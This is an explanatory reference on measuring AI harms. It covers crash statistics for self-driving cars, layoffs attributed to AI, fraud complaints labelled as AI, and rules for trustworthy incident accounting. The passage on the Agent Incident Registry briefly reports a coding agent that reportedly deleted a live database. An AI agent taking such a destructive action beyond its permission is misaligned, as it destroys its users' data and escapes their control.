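People mostly used Autopilot on freeways, where crashes are less common per mile. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles on freeways and four on other roads, and a system doesn't change either rate. If 90% of the system's miles are on freeways, it will have 1.3 crashes per million miles. Human drivers who do 30% of their miles on freeways will have 3.1. The system will look 58% safer only because more of its miles are on freeways.

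The two sides also defined crashes differently. Tesla mainly counted crashes in which an airbag or similar device was triggered, while the US average included many milder crashes that people reported to the police. Waymo's human baselines give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Human drivers in its cities have 1.06 crashes per million miles in which their own airbag inflates, while nationally 3.3 vehicles per million miles are in police-reported crashes. Mixing the two definitions could therefore make one group of drivers look about three times as safe as another when both are equally safe.

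Even if the roads and definitions were the same, Tesla's figures would measure a human and a computer driving together. When the human takes the wheel and avoids a crash, that mile still counts as a safe one for the system. People may also switch Autopilot off in heavy rain or roadworks, which would put the hardest driving in the "without Autopilot" group. Randomly offering the feature to some owners and not others would be a much better test.

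### When the system switches off before a crash

In a 2022 investigation of Autopilot crashes, many of them into parked emergency vehicles, NHTSA reported that Autopilot had switched off, on average, less than a second before impact. Tesla's stated rule was to count a crash if Autopilot had been on at any time in the last five seconds, so a crash would still count if Autopilot switched off one second before impact. Some critics had suspected Tesla of using the late switch-offs to keep crashes out of its statistics.

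It is harder to decide how recently the system must have been on for a crash to count as an Autopilot crash. Suppose there were 100 crashes in which drivers had used the system at some point during the trip. It was still on at impact in 40, had switched off within the previous five seconds in 30, and had switched off five to 30 seconds before impact in another 20. The count is 40 if the system must be on at impact, 70 with a five-second window, and 90 with a 30-second window. Any crash the rule excludes moves into the "without Autopilot" group, which makes the system look better by both lowering its own count and raising the count it is compared with.

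A short limit on the time between switch-off and impact can miss crashes in which the driver gets control back too late to recover. Under NHTSA's longer limit of 30 seconds, a car at 60 mph can travel half a mile after switch-off, and the driver may make a separate mistake in that time. That limit is sensible for finding possible defects, but it would be a poor definition of a crash that the system caused. Publishing the time between switch-off and impact would let readers apply several limits. Teoh and colleagues also want NHTSA to record who or what was driving immediately before impact. In their study, they counted a crash as automated if a human supervisor took over only to try to avoid it.

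### Deaths and harms outside the count

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low. In the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, we would expect about six fatal crashes in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had three crashes with serious injuries or worse, which would include any known deaths. If all three were fatal, a total of three or fewer would still occur by chance about 15% of the time at the human rate.

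The mileage needed depends on how much safer the cars are. This table gives the mileage for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, treating the human rate as exact.

| True reduction in fatal crashes | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 330 million |
| 50% | About 1.1 billion |
| 20% | About 8 billion |

Waymo could therefore soon have enough miles to show a very large reduction in deaths, but showing a modest one would take much longer. The older miles might no longer apply after a major software change or a move onto freeways.

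Some harms are missing from these figures. In March 2026 a Waymo car reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such delays rarely appear in the federal data, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, with good reason, because police data don't list untouched vehicles either. But if a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the injury isn't counted, even if the robotaxi contributed, so the 82% can't cover every injury the cars may cause. Cities could record blocked roads and delayed ambulances per million miles, for both robotaxis and human drivers.

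Robotaxis could also add traffic, which affects net harm. Waymo argues that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% before its service increased crashes overall. The threshold would be much higher if its cars only replaced human driving. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo's cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced to cause as many. But if passengers would otherwise have taken a train, even a very safe car could add a few crashes.

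## Can employers and fraud victims tell whether AI was the cause?

Most figures on AI layoffs and AI fraud depend on somebody naming the cause, whereas researchers can compare crash rates without asking what caused each crash. Layoff figures rely on the employer, who may know the reason but has an interest in making it sound good. The source for fraud is usually the victim, who has little reason to lie but often can't tell a cloned voice from a person doing a good impression.

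### How Challenger counts AI layoffs

The best-known US figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies pay to help laid-off staff find new jobs. It adds up the job cuts that employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gives, such as restructuring, closing, economic conditions or, since 2023, AI. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

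AI's share of all announced job cuts rose from under 5% to 21%, faster than the number of cuts attributed to AI, because the total fell. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in those eleven months, down from 1,170,821 a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). More than half of the drop came from government, which had made very large cuts in 2025. If the total had stayed the same, AI's share would have been 12%.

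Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) presents employers' stated reasons for job cuts as causes. In three consecutive sentences, it states that AI "was cited for" 6,280 cuts in November 2025, "is responsible for" 54,694 that year and "has led to" 71,683 since 2023, although all three numbers come from the same kind of employer statement.

The cuts are also plans, so when Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that employers "shed 75,321 jobs" in November, some of those people may keep their jobs for years. Procter & Gamble, for example, announced that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and this one plan may account for much of the month's total. Nor can anyone subtract the plans from the official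 job figure in Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), which is the net change in jobs after hiring.

Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI vary widely. Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026) gives 15,341 for March. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) gives 20,992 for November, more than 16 times October's figure, and its running total since 2023 implies only 142 for December 2025. AI is unlikely to have replaced 16 times as many people in November as in October. A few large announcements would easily produce this pattern.

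Coding adds another uncertainty. "Restructuring" describes what a company is doing, not why, so cuts at a company that restructures around AI could fit either that code or the AI code. Employers gave restructuring as the reason for 128,255 cuts in the first eleven months of 2025. Moving a fifth of those to AI would have raised the AI total by 47%. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a stricter standard from Challenger and the labour data firm Lightcast, under which a plan must name the work AI changes. Coding cuts as AI only when they meet that standard would make the count smaller but more informative.

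### A checkbox that nobody ticked

New York's WARN Act requires large employers to notify the state before a mass layoff. Since March 2025, the notice form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff, and employers who tick it must name the technology. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) found that none of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in a little over a year had ticked the box.

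Chance is a poor explanation for the zero. If technology had contributed to 5% of layoffs, and every employer had answered honestly, the probability of no ticks in 160 independent notices would be

$$0.95^{160} \approx 0.0003$$

The 5% is close to AI's share of the job cuts Challenger recorded in 2025, although a share of cuts needn't match a share of companies. The question also covers ordinary automation, which makes a count of zero harder to believe. This checkbox probably misses true cases, whereas the problem with the pregnancy checkbox on US death certificates was false ticks.

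Some employers may not have understood the question. New York changed the form without changing the law, so companies may wonder, as National Law Review notes, whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, and whether AI must be the only reason for the layoff. Other states have chosen different wording. California's rule takes effect in July 2027, according to Giella, and Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) describes its main condition.

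| Rule | Link to AI or automation |
|---|---|
| New York's form | It "contributed" to the layoff |
| Connecticut, since October 2026 | The layoff is connected to it |
| California, from July 2027 | It caused the layoff |
| A bill proposed in New York | It caused the job losses "in whole or in substantial part" |

Suppose a company loses its biggest customer and has to cut 800 jobs, and new AI software lets it cut 200 more. AI contributed to a layoff of 1,000 people, but only 200 of them would have kept their jobs without it. Under New York's wording, someone adding up the notices would probably count all 1,000. The company's lawyers might decide that the right number under California's wording is zero, because the lost customer caused the layoff.

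### What to tell investors and what to tell the state

A company has reasons to explain a layoff differently to different audiences. Investors may see a layoff as a sign of falling sales or earlier overhiring, but if the chief executive attributes it to AI, it sounds like progress. Critics call exaggerated claims of this kind "AI washing".

Attributing a layoff to AI on a state form brings no such benefit. In Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025), the head of a human resources software company warns that doing so carries "real reputational risk". The proposed New York bill would also entitle affected workers to 90 days of continued pay or retraining, with penalties of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations. If it passes, companies could attribute fewer layoffs to AI because doing so would cost them more.

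The two explanations can differ without anyone lying. An executive may be describing how the company will work in 2030, while the form covers the people leaving in 90 days. A company might also cut staff to pay for data centres. AI would be a but-for cause of those layoffs even though it hadn't taken over anyone's work, so an honest manager could answer either way when asked whether AI was the cause.

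Nobody seems to know how often companies exaggerate or conceal AI's role. Researchers could match each New York layoff notice to what the company told investors about the same layoff, then count how often the explanations conflict. Mismatches wouldn't show which explanation was true, but they would show how much the count of layoffs attributed to AI depends on whether companies are reporting to the state or to investors.

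### Comparing exposed and unexposed workers

Economists can estimate AI's effect without relying on the employer's explanation. They compare workers whose tasks AI can do with workers whose tasks it can't, before and after chatbots became common. The estimate is the change for the first group minus the change for the second.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of US workers. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment among people aged 22–25 fell by 6% in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by 6–9% among older workers in the same occupations. After allowing for shocks to whole firms, they found a 13% relative decline in employment for young workers in the most exposed jobs.

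*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) uses résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 US firms to compare adopters of generative AI with other firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for people to integrate generative AI. Six quarters into the comparison, junior employment at adopters was nearly 8% lower relative to other firms. The adopters had mostly slowed hiring instead of dismissing more people.

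*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, to official records of their earnings and hours. It found that chatbots had no significant effect on either, and its confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, also found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed US workers since late 2022, although they saw tentative signs of slower hiring of young people.

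These results conflict less than they seem to. If firms keep their staff but hire fewer beginners, a survey of people in work will show little change. A graduate who can't find a first job and goes back to university isn't counted as unemployed in the official figures. Denmark may also differ from the United States, and the Danish data end in 2024.

It is less certain that AI caused the slower hiring, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results when they excluded technology firms, which weakens the overhiring explanation. But their adjustment for firm-wide shocks can't remove a shock that hit beginners in exposed occupations at every firm. In Lichtinger and Hosseini's study, the firms that adopted AI early may have been about to cut junior hiring anyway.

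We can't directly convert even a sound comparison into a number of lost jobs. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs. AI displaces 100 of the exposed workers, and all of them find work in the other group. Employment is now 900 in the exposed group and 1,100 in the other. Exposed employment has fallen by 20 percentage points relative to the comparison group, even though total employment hasn't changed.

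Most of the evidence also predates the 2026 surge in Challenger's figures, so it can't confirm or refute this year's announcements. It does suggest that layoffs may be the wrong place to look. Neither Challenger's cuts nor New York's notices include jobs that companies never advertised.

New York's AI Labor Information Act would require companies with more than 50 employees to report each year how many positions they left unfilled because of AI, and how many jobs AI created. In August 2026 the bill was awaiting the governor's signature, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Employers would still have to judge for themselves whether AI was the cause, and those judgments would be harder to check than the numbers of vacancies and workers in each occupation.

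### Workers in the incident databases

The AI incident databases are an even poorer source for job losses. For *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched the OECD's monitor, AIM, for US incidents from January 2023 to July 2024 that affected workers, and found 600. AIM labelled 35% of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25% of all its incidents. The share was 70% in arts and entertainment. Ledford points to the Hollywood strikes as an explanation, since journalists covered them heavily regardless of how many people AI had harmed.

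The AIID had no label for workers, so Ledford searched 721 incidents for words such as "firing" and "scheduling", read the results and kept 57. Only four of these came from searching for "unemployment". Many of the 57 concerned people who had kept their jobs, and the harms included injuries, exhausting schedules and biased assessments. A labour inspector can use such records to spot a dangerous warehouse robot or an unfair scheduling program, but not to count the jobs AI has eliminated, since a company that quietly stops hiring rarely makes the news.

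### How a fraud becomes "AI-enabled"

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from people who have lost money online. Its report for 2025 was the first to track AI as a descriptor of complaints, according to Mengesha and colleagues, who give these figures:

| Complaints with the AI descriptor, 2025 | Reported losses |
|---|---|
| All types of fraud | $893 million |
| Investment fraud (about 4,400 complaints) | $632 million |
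| "Distress scams", in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble | About $5 million |

An AI descriptor on a fraud complaint shows that the complaint mentioned AI, which is weaker than a finding that the criminal used it. Victims know how much they sent, when, and whom they believed they were paying, but they rarely know how the criminal produced the voice they heard. Written messages are even harder to attribute to AI, because a criminal who writes well could produce a fluent email without a language model.

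Suppose 1,000 people lose money to callers posing as relatives, and 100 of them are fooled by cloned voices. In the first year, 30 of those 100 victims suspect AI, and so do 90 of the other 900. Then a documentary about voice cloning makes everyone more suspicious.

| | Victims | Blame AI in year one | Blame AI after the documentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| Human impersonator | 900 | 90 | 180 |
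| **Total** | **1,000** | **120** | **230** |

The first year's total of 120 is close to the true 100 only by luck, since three-quarters of the labels are wrong. The total then nearly doubles with no additional clones. The AI-labelled losses therefore aren't a reliable minimum. They could be too low, because many victims don't suspect AI or don't complain, or too high, because others wrongly suspect it.

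The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sorts complaints by type of scam, which victims do know. Its "imposter scam" category covers anyone who pretended to be a person or organisation the victim trusted, whatever technology they used. People reported losing $2.95 billion to such scams in 2024, up 9% from 2023. Mengesha and colleagues treat this as an upper limit for voice-clone fraud, because every voice-clone scam is also an imposter scam. The limit applies only to reported losses, though, so actual voice-clone losses could be higher if most victims don't report them.

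Investigators can learn more than victims if they have a recording of the call or find cloning software on the swindler's computer. That evidence would establish how the criminal produced the voice, but not that the theft depended on cloning. In the earlier example, the swindler could have imitated the grandson himself.

### How many people heard a fake voice?

Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify trends in both kinds of fraud with their four-part questions. For voice cloning, they found 11 matching incidents in the AIID for 2022–2023 and 101 for 2024–2025. They measured exposure as the number of US adults a scammer could reach by phone, about 257 million. Since harm was rising and exposure was flat, they classified the trend as Escalating.

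They call this denominator "rather weak". When exposure doesn't change, harm per exposure rises whenever harm does, so the classification just repeats the harm trend. The more useful denominator is the number of people who received a call with a cloned voice. Suppose such calls increased from 1 million to 4 million and the number of victims doubled from 1,000 to 2,000. The rate per adult would double even though the rate per call fell by half, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. People would be getting better at spotting fake voices while more of them lost money.

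The trend in harm is also uncertain. The database matches rose about ninefold between the two periods, while reported imposter losses grew by only 9% in a year. Perhaps swindlers replaced their old methods with cloned voices and stole about as much as before. Journalists may also have become more interested in voice cloning. Either way, AI would not have caused anything close to a ninefold rise in fraud.

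For investment scams that use deepfakes, such as a fake video of a celebrity recommending a cryptocurrency, changing the denominator changed how the trend was classified. An earlier version of the paper used the 249 million US adults who are online and classified the trend as Escalating. In the current version, Mengesha and colleagues instead use the number of fraudulent offers people received, including those they ignored. Nobody records that number, so the trend became Unclassifiable. They think exposure has more likely than not grown faster than harm, which would make the trend Mitigating and mean that harm per offer is falling rather than rising.

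The estimated number of victims was also extremely uncertain. The AIID had 13 matching incidents for 2024 and 21 for 2025, but the language model's upper estimate of the victims in them rose from 1,101 to 970,166. The 2025 figure is 23 times the number of complaints the FBI received in 2024 about "pig butchering", a common scam in which a criminal befriends the victim and then proposes a cryptocurrency investment. The FBI associates these scams with tools for making fake media. But the $5.8 billion that victims lost to them in 2024 shouldn't be included in a total of losses caused by AI, because a scammer can run the whole scheme with ordinary text messages and stolen photographs.

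### Forecasts and recorded losses

The largest figures for AI fraud are forecasts. In 2024 Deloitte's Center for Financial Services predicted that generative AI could help push US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The 2023 figure covers fraud with and without AI, so at most the $27.7 billion increase, not the full $40 billion, could be due to AI, and only if fraud would otherwise have stayed level. That is unlikely, since investment fraud losses reported to the FBI had already risen from $3.31 billion in 2022 to $4.57 billion in 2023.

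The FBI's $893 million for 2025 is a total of losses that people reported, even if the AI label is doubtful. Plotting it on the same graph as Deloitte's $40 billion would be misleading, because the gap between them would mostly reflect the difference between AI-labelled fraud and all fraud.

Security companies also publish figures on the growth in fraud attempts. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 1,300% increase in deepfake fraud attempts at call centres from 2024 to 2025. That is 14 times as many, but the percentage doesn't show whether attempts rose from 10 to 140 or from 10,000 to 140,000. The figure counts only detected attempts, so better detection would raise it even if criminals did nothing new. Many of the companies that publish such figures also sell the detectors.

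Forecasts of job losses aren't evidence that AI caused any of the layoffs so far, even if they prove right. For example, Giella quotes a US senator who said experts expect AI to raise unemployment to as much as 10–20% within five years. Unemployment was 4% in November 2026.

### Which statements are usable

People report most reliably on what they observed or decided themselves. An employer knows how many people it dismissed and which software it bought, and a fraud victim knows how much money they lost.

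| Statement | Usable for | Not usable for |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' reasons in Challenger's count | Tracking which industries say they are replacing staff with AI | Counting jobs lost to AI |
| New York's checkbox | Comparing what a company tells the state and its investors | Showing that AI caused no layoffs |
| Victims' accounts of a fraud | The amount, the date and the lie they believed | Whether a voice or text was synthetic |
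| The FBI's AI descriptor | Choosing complaints for technical examination | A total, or a minimum, for AI fraud |

Challenger's count recorded a real change in what companies say. In November 2026, many of the job cuts that employers attributed to AI came from insurers and consumer goods makers, not just technology companies. Economists could therefore examine hiring in those industries next.

Small audits would make the other statements more useful. New York could choose 50 notices at random and ask each employer which tasks the departing staff did and who or what does them now. The FBI could test a random sample of recorded fraud calls, including those whose victims never mentioned AI. If examiners found cloned voices in 20 of 200 calls, the share among all recorded calls would be about 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 15%, assuming the examiners made no mistakes. Repeating the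 test every year would show whether cloning was spreading, even if victims' suspicions rose and fell with the news.

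## What rules should a trustworthy account of AI harms follow?

Several groups have proposed better ways to report AI incidents, and health statisticians have had their own reporting standard since 2016. These proposals would make the records clearer, but someone could follow all of them and still publish a circular count.

### What existing proposals offer and lack

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. It identifies seven choices that the designers of a reporting system must make.

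| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning how to prevent harm, or holding companies to account |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, third parties or governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk developed | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
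| What follows a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, an audit or regulatory action |

The policy goal of a reporting system limits most of its other design choices. One system can rarely serve both to learn from mistakes and to penalize them, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. Wei and Heim therefore expect that pursuing both goals could require separate systems. They do not discuss how to use the reports to count the harms that AI caused.

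Sidhu and colleagues drafted a template for a single report. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and describe what the system did under the instruction "Avoid causal explanations". They enter suspected causes in a separate part of the form. This improves on news stories, which usually mix description with suspected causes. But the template records how many users a harm affected, not how many people used the system, so nobody could calculate a rate from the answers. It also has no field for the number of harms to expect without AI. The OECD form by Perset and colleagues has an optional item on how widely a system is used, but the possible answers, which range from "pilot project" to "widespread deployment", are too vague to provide a denominator.

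*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates realised harm from demonstrated capability. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database, which the registry classes as realised harm. It classes the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that exposed confidential data to attackers as a demonstrated capability, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

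Of the registry's 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm, but this share depends mostly on who publishes. Among real attacks and accidents without an attacker, 179 of 202 records involve realised harm, compared with 5 of 285 security disclosures and research demonstrations. Twice as many disclosures and demonstrations of the same kind would have lowered the share to about 24%, with almost no change in actual harm. Kumar and colleagues state that the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates or causal effects because it has no denominators or comparison systems. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents.

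GATHER, the standard for reporting health estimates, is the closest fit for estimates of total AI harm. It was written by a group the WHO convened, and *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting* (Stevens, Alkema and colleagues, 2016) sets out its 18 items. Authors must define the population and period, name their funders, describe every data source, give their formulas, and provide access to data and code. They must also state which sources of uncertainty their intervals leave out and explain any change from earlier estimates. GATHER covers estimates of deaths attributable to smoking, so it would probably cover estimates of deaths attributable to chatbots.

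Stevens and colleagues stress that following GATHER doesn't make a study good. GATHER requires researchers to explain how they chose their model, but they may choose it after seeing the results. A researcher could try ten baselines, publish the most dramatic result and still comply by describing the choice openly.

### Nine rules

The following rules are this reference's own synthesis. No organisation has adopted them as a set, but most are already normal practice somewhere in medicine, official statistics or road safety.

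| Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Record the event before judging its cause | A first guess becomes part of the facts |
| Define the harm without mentioning AI | Every case involves AI by definition |
| Trace each case to an independent source | One claim counts several times |
| Have two coders grade causation blind to each other, and publish their agreement | One person's opinion looks like a measurement |
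| Fix the baseline in advance, and report at least two | Analysts pick the baseline that gives the answer they want |
| Publish the exposure figure and who supplied it | A popular product looks dangerous, or a company's own figure looks independent |
| Report gross and net harm separately | Lives saved hide deaths caused, or the reverse |
| Give a range, and abstain when the evidence doesn't support one | A guess looks precise |
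| Keep old definitions running when new ones start | A change in counting looks like a change in harm |

An entry for a suicide might give the man's age, the date of death, the 60 messages he exchanged with a chatbot the evening before, and its replies when he mentioned suicide. Any opinion that the chatbot drove him to it belongs in a separate field, which someone else fills in later. The collection should also start from all suicides, or a random sample of them, not from suicides that someone has already connected with AI. *Whose Risks Count?* shows how easily a judgment about cause can enter into the selection of cases. Its screening instructions admit a news event only if an AI system "is part of how the harm came about". That is reasonable for a study of AI incidents, but using the resulting collection as evidence of AI's role would be circular.

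Independent sources matter as much as independent events. A coroner's file and a chat log are two sources for one death, while five articles about the same lawsuit count as one source. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 of their 602 candidates into other records, and skipping even this removal of plain duplicates would have inflated the registry by 24%. They also excluded 52 leads for which they could not retrieve a supporting source. In doubtful cases, *Whose Risks Count?* keeps records separate, because a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed merge only leaves a duplicate. This policy is sensible for an archive, but it raises the count. A careful count would give totals both with the doubtful pairs merged and with them separate.

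India's Million Death Study is a good model for coding causes. Fieldworkers interviewed someone close to each person who had died, and two physicians separately assigned a cause from the interview record. If they disagreed, they exchanged codes and keywords anonymously, and a senior physician settled any remaining disagreement. Hsiao, Morris and colleagues (2012), in *Factors Associated with Physician Agreement on Verbal Autopsy*, found that the first two physicians agreed on the type of injury in 77.9% of 11,509 deaths, with a kappa of 0.74. Among people aged 70 or over, kappa was only 0.44, so coders should publish agreement for each important group as well as overall.

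AI researchers can also measure how well independent coders agree. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* had two people code the incidents independently, and measured their agreement on a random 150 before they discussed their differences. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the way the system failed. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so the paper treats its findings about failures as provisional. Agreement on the but-for test would probably be lower. In the agent registry, the second reviewer could see the first one's labels, so Kumar and colleagues are right not to give an agreement figure.

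Blind coding costs more, but the extra cost may be temporary. *How Much Does a Verbal Autopsy Based Mortality Surveillance System Cost* describes a project in rural India that switched from two physicians to one after the two agreed on 94% of 1,329 deaths in the first year. They only had to agree on a broad chapter of diseases, which is much easier than deciding whether a chatbot made a difference. A project on AI should keep the second coder until the two agree on that question.

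An agency would fix its baselines by publishing a dated plan before it sees the year's death counts. In the plan, it would name at least two baselines and specify which one will give the headline figure. If one baseline shows more deaths than expected and another shows fewer, the agency should publish all the results without a headline figure.

An exposure figure needs a unit, a source and a note on whether anyone outside the company checked it. The unit matters because a million users, a million conversations and a million hours are very different amounts of use. The RAVE checklist for automated driving research already recommends using matching measures of exposure.

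If a study measured only an excess, it should leave the field for gross harm blank. Doubt about causes should widen the range. Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 records in which the AI's role was debatable and calculated that these could move the share of realised harm among cases where an agent had acted from 33%, as coded, to anywhere between 27% and 42%. When either the observed number or the baseline is missing, the account should abstain. Mengesha and colleagues already treat abstention as a valid result in their evidence tiers.

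Counting cases under both the old and new definitions for a year or more lets readers separate the effect of the new definition from a real change in harm. If an agency finds 200 cases in 2026 under its old definition and 300 under its new one, then 330 under the new one in 2027, the real rise is about 10%. Without the overlap, readers would see 200 followed by 330 and conclude that harm had grown by 65%.

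### "Chatbots caused N deaths last year"

The table applies the rules to this claim for the United States in 2025. The form covers suicides rather than all deaths, because a suicide and a death after bad medical advice need different baselines.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Event records | Death registers list suicides, but seem to have no standard entry for chatbot use | Partly filled |
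| Definition of the harm | Death by suicide | Filled |
| Independent sources | Lawsuits, inquests and news stories link more than 20 deaths to ChatGPT, over several years and in more than one country | Partly filled, with no list for 2025 |
| Blind coding and agreement | | Empty |
| Suicides observed among chatbot users | | Empty |
| First baseline | 12,780, if users had the national suicide rate | Provisional |
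| Second baseline, from similar people who don't use chatbots | | Empty |
| Exposure | About 90 million adults who had ever used ChatGPT, from a Pew survey | Partly filled, without teenagers, other chatbots or amount of use |
| Deaths caused (gross harm) | | Empty |
| Deaths prevented | | Empty |
| Excess (net harm) | | Empty |
| Range for N | None | Abstain |
| Result under the previous definition | No earlier series exists | Not applicable |

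The form supports only a statement about how many deaths people have linked to ChatGPT. N can't be 20, because that is the number of allegations, or zero, because an empty field isn't a measurement.

The most important gap is the number of suicides among users, because without it there is nothing to compare with a baseline. Suppose a health agency linked the records and found 13,100. That is 320 more than the first baseline of 12,780, with a range of about 100 to 540 from chance alone. If the second baseline, which allows for users' loneliness and illness, is 13,300, there were 200 fewer deaths than expected, with a range from about 420 fewer to 20 more. An honest agency would report a net effect somewhere between 420 fewer deaths and 540 more, and would still leave N blank. This would be far more informative than today's form because, if both baselines were reasonable, it would rule out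 a net effect of thousands of deaths in either direction.

### When a warning can't wait

Filling in such a form could take years, and people might die in the meantime. Vaccine safety agencies deal with this by separating early warning from accounting. The US National Academies call spotting a possible problem in early data "signal detection" and the follow-up "signal evaluation".

RotaShield, a vaccine against a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants, went on sale in the United States in 1998. Less than a year later, officials suspended its use because of 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*. The reports couldn't show how many cases the vaccine had caused, but officials didn't need that estimate to suspend its use. A national case-control study then found a raised risk of intussusception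 3 to 14 days after vaccination. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* puts the excess at about one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

The effect was easy to confirm because every infant had a vaccination date. Between 18 and 56 in 100,000 American infants develop the condition in their first year anyway, or roughly 0.6 to 1.8 in any 12-day period. If most of the 10 additional cases per 100,000 fell within one such period, they would stand out. Chatbot use has no such date, so a warning about chatbots would usually take longer to confirm or dismiss.

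An alert system for AI could accept any report on suspicion alone and publish it as "cause not assessed". Each alert should require the company to keep the relevant logs, which it might otherwise delete within 30 days. A regulator could also issue a warning or restrict a feature while the evidence is still weak, if the possible harm is grave and the restriction would inconvenience users little. The restriction should have a review date, so that it doesn't become permanent if the suspicion was mistaken.

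Near misses belong in the alert system as well, but not in a total of harms. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A total of all those incidents would mostly count events in which nobody was hurt.

People will still be tempted to read alerts as a death toll. Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System* explains that VAERS, the database that received the RotaShield reports, is an early warning system and isn't meant to determine whether a vaccine caused an illness. Yet a 2025 memo at the FDA, the US drug regulator, attributed children's deaths to COVID-19 vaccination and mentioned VAERS. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025) noted that VAERS holds unconfirmed reports and that the FDA had not yet revealed how it had tied the deaths to the vaccine. Since labeling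 the database evidently isn't enough to prevent confusion, it would help if only the accounting agency could publish official totals and if every alert linked to the agency's latest total.

When someone records who was exposed to a possible cause of harm, a sound comparison can take weeks instead of years, as vaccine monitoring shows. Since 1990 CDC has worked with a group of US health organisations on the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses a study number to connect each member's vaccinations with later diagnoses. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that the Datalink covers more than nine million people at a time. Every week, researchers check whether particular illnesses are more common after a vaccine than in a comparison group, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)*. No comparable system seems to exist for chatbots.

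### Companies that benefit from doubt

A company could welcome rules that so often end in "abstain". Wei and Heim describe how car makers exploited vague rules on reporting safety defects by denying that defects existed and giving regulators confusing answers. One later recalled its cars for problems it had said were unrelated to safety. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then stayed silent even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches. Companies have also used confidential settlements to hide defects from the public, and some may keep fewer records because they fear lawsuits.

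The rules should apply equally to reassuring claims. A company that advertises its chatbot as saving lives would have to complete the same form, and would leave the same fields empty. Each empty field should also name whoever holds the missing data. For suicides among users, writing "OpenAI has not shared the records needed" instead of "unknown" would make it much harder for the company to avoid scrutiny.

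Nobody needs a death toll before fixing an obviously dangerous reply. If a chatbot tells a patient to take a weekly drug every day, its developer should correct it the same day. The nine rules apply to claims about how many people were harmed. A regulator that postponed every repair until someone had filled in the form would be misusing them. The objection is still partly right, because politicians respond to numbers, and a real harm without one may get less attention than it deserves.

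### When data holders refuse

Voluntary reporting can work well, but companies may not take part. Pilots and other aviation workers have filed more than two million reports with a confidential NASA scheme since 1975. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator can't normally use the reports to punish them. When the US railway regulator copied the scheme, only 23 of 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI, where competing companies already resist sharing technical information.

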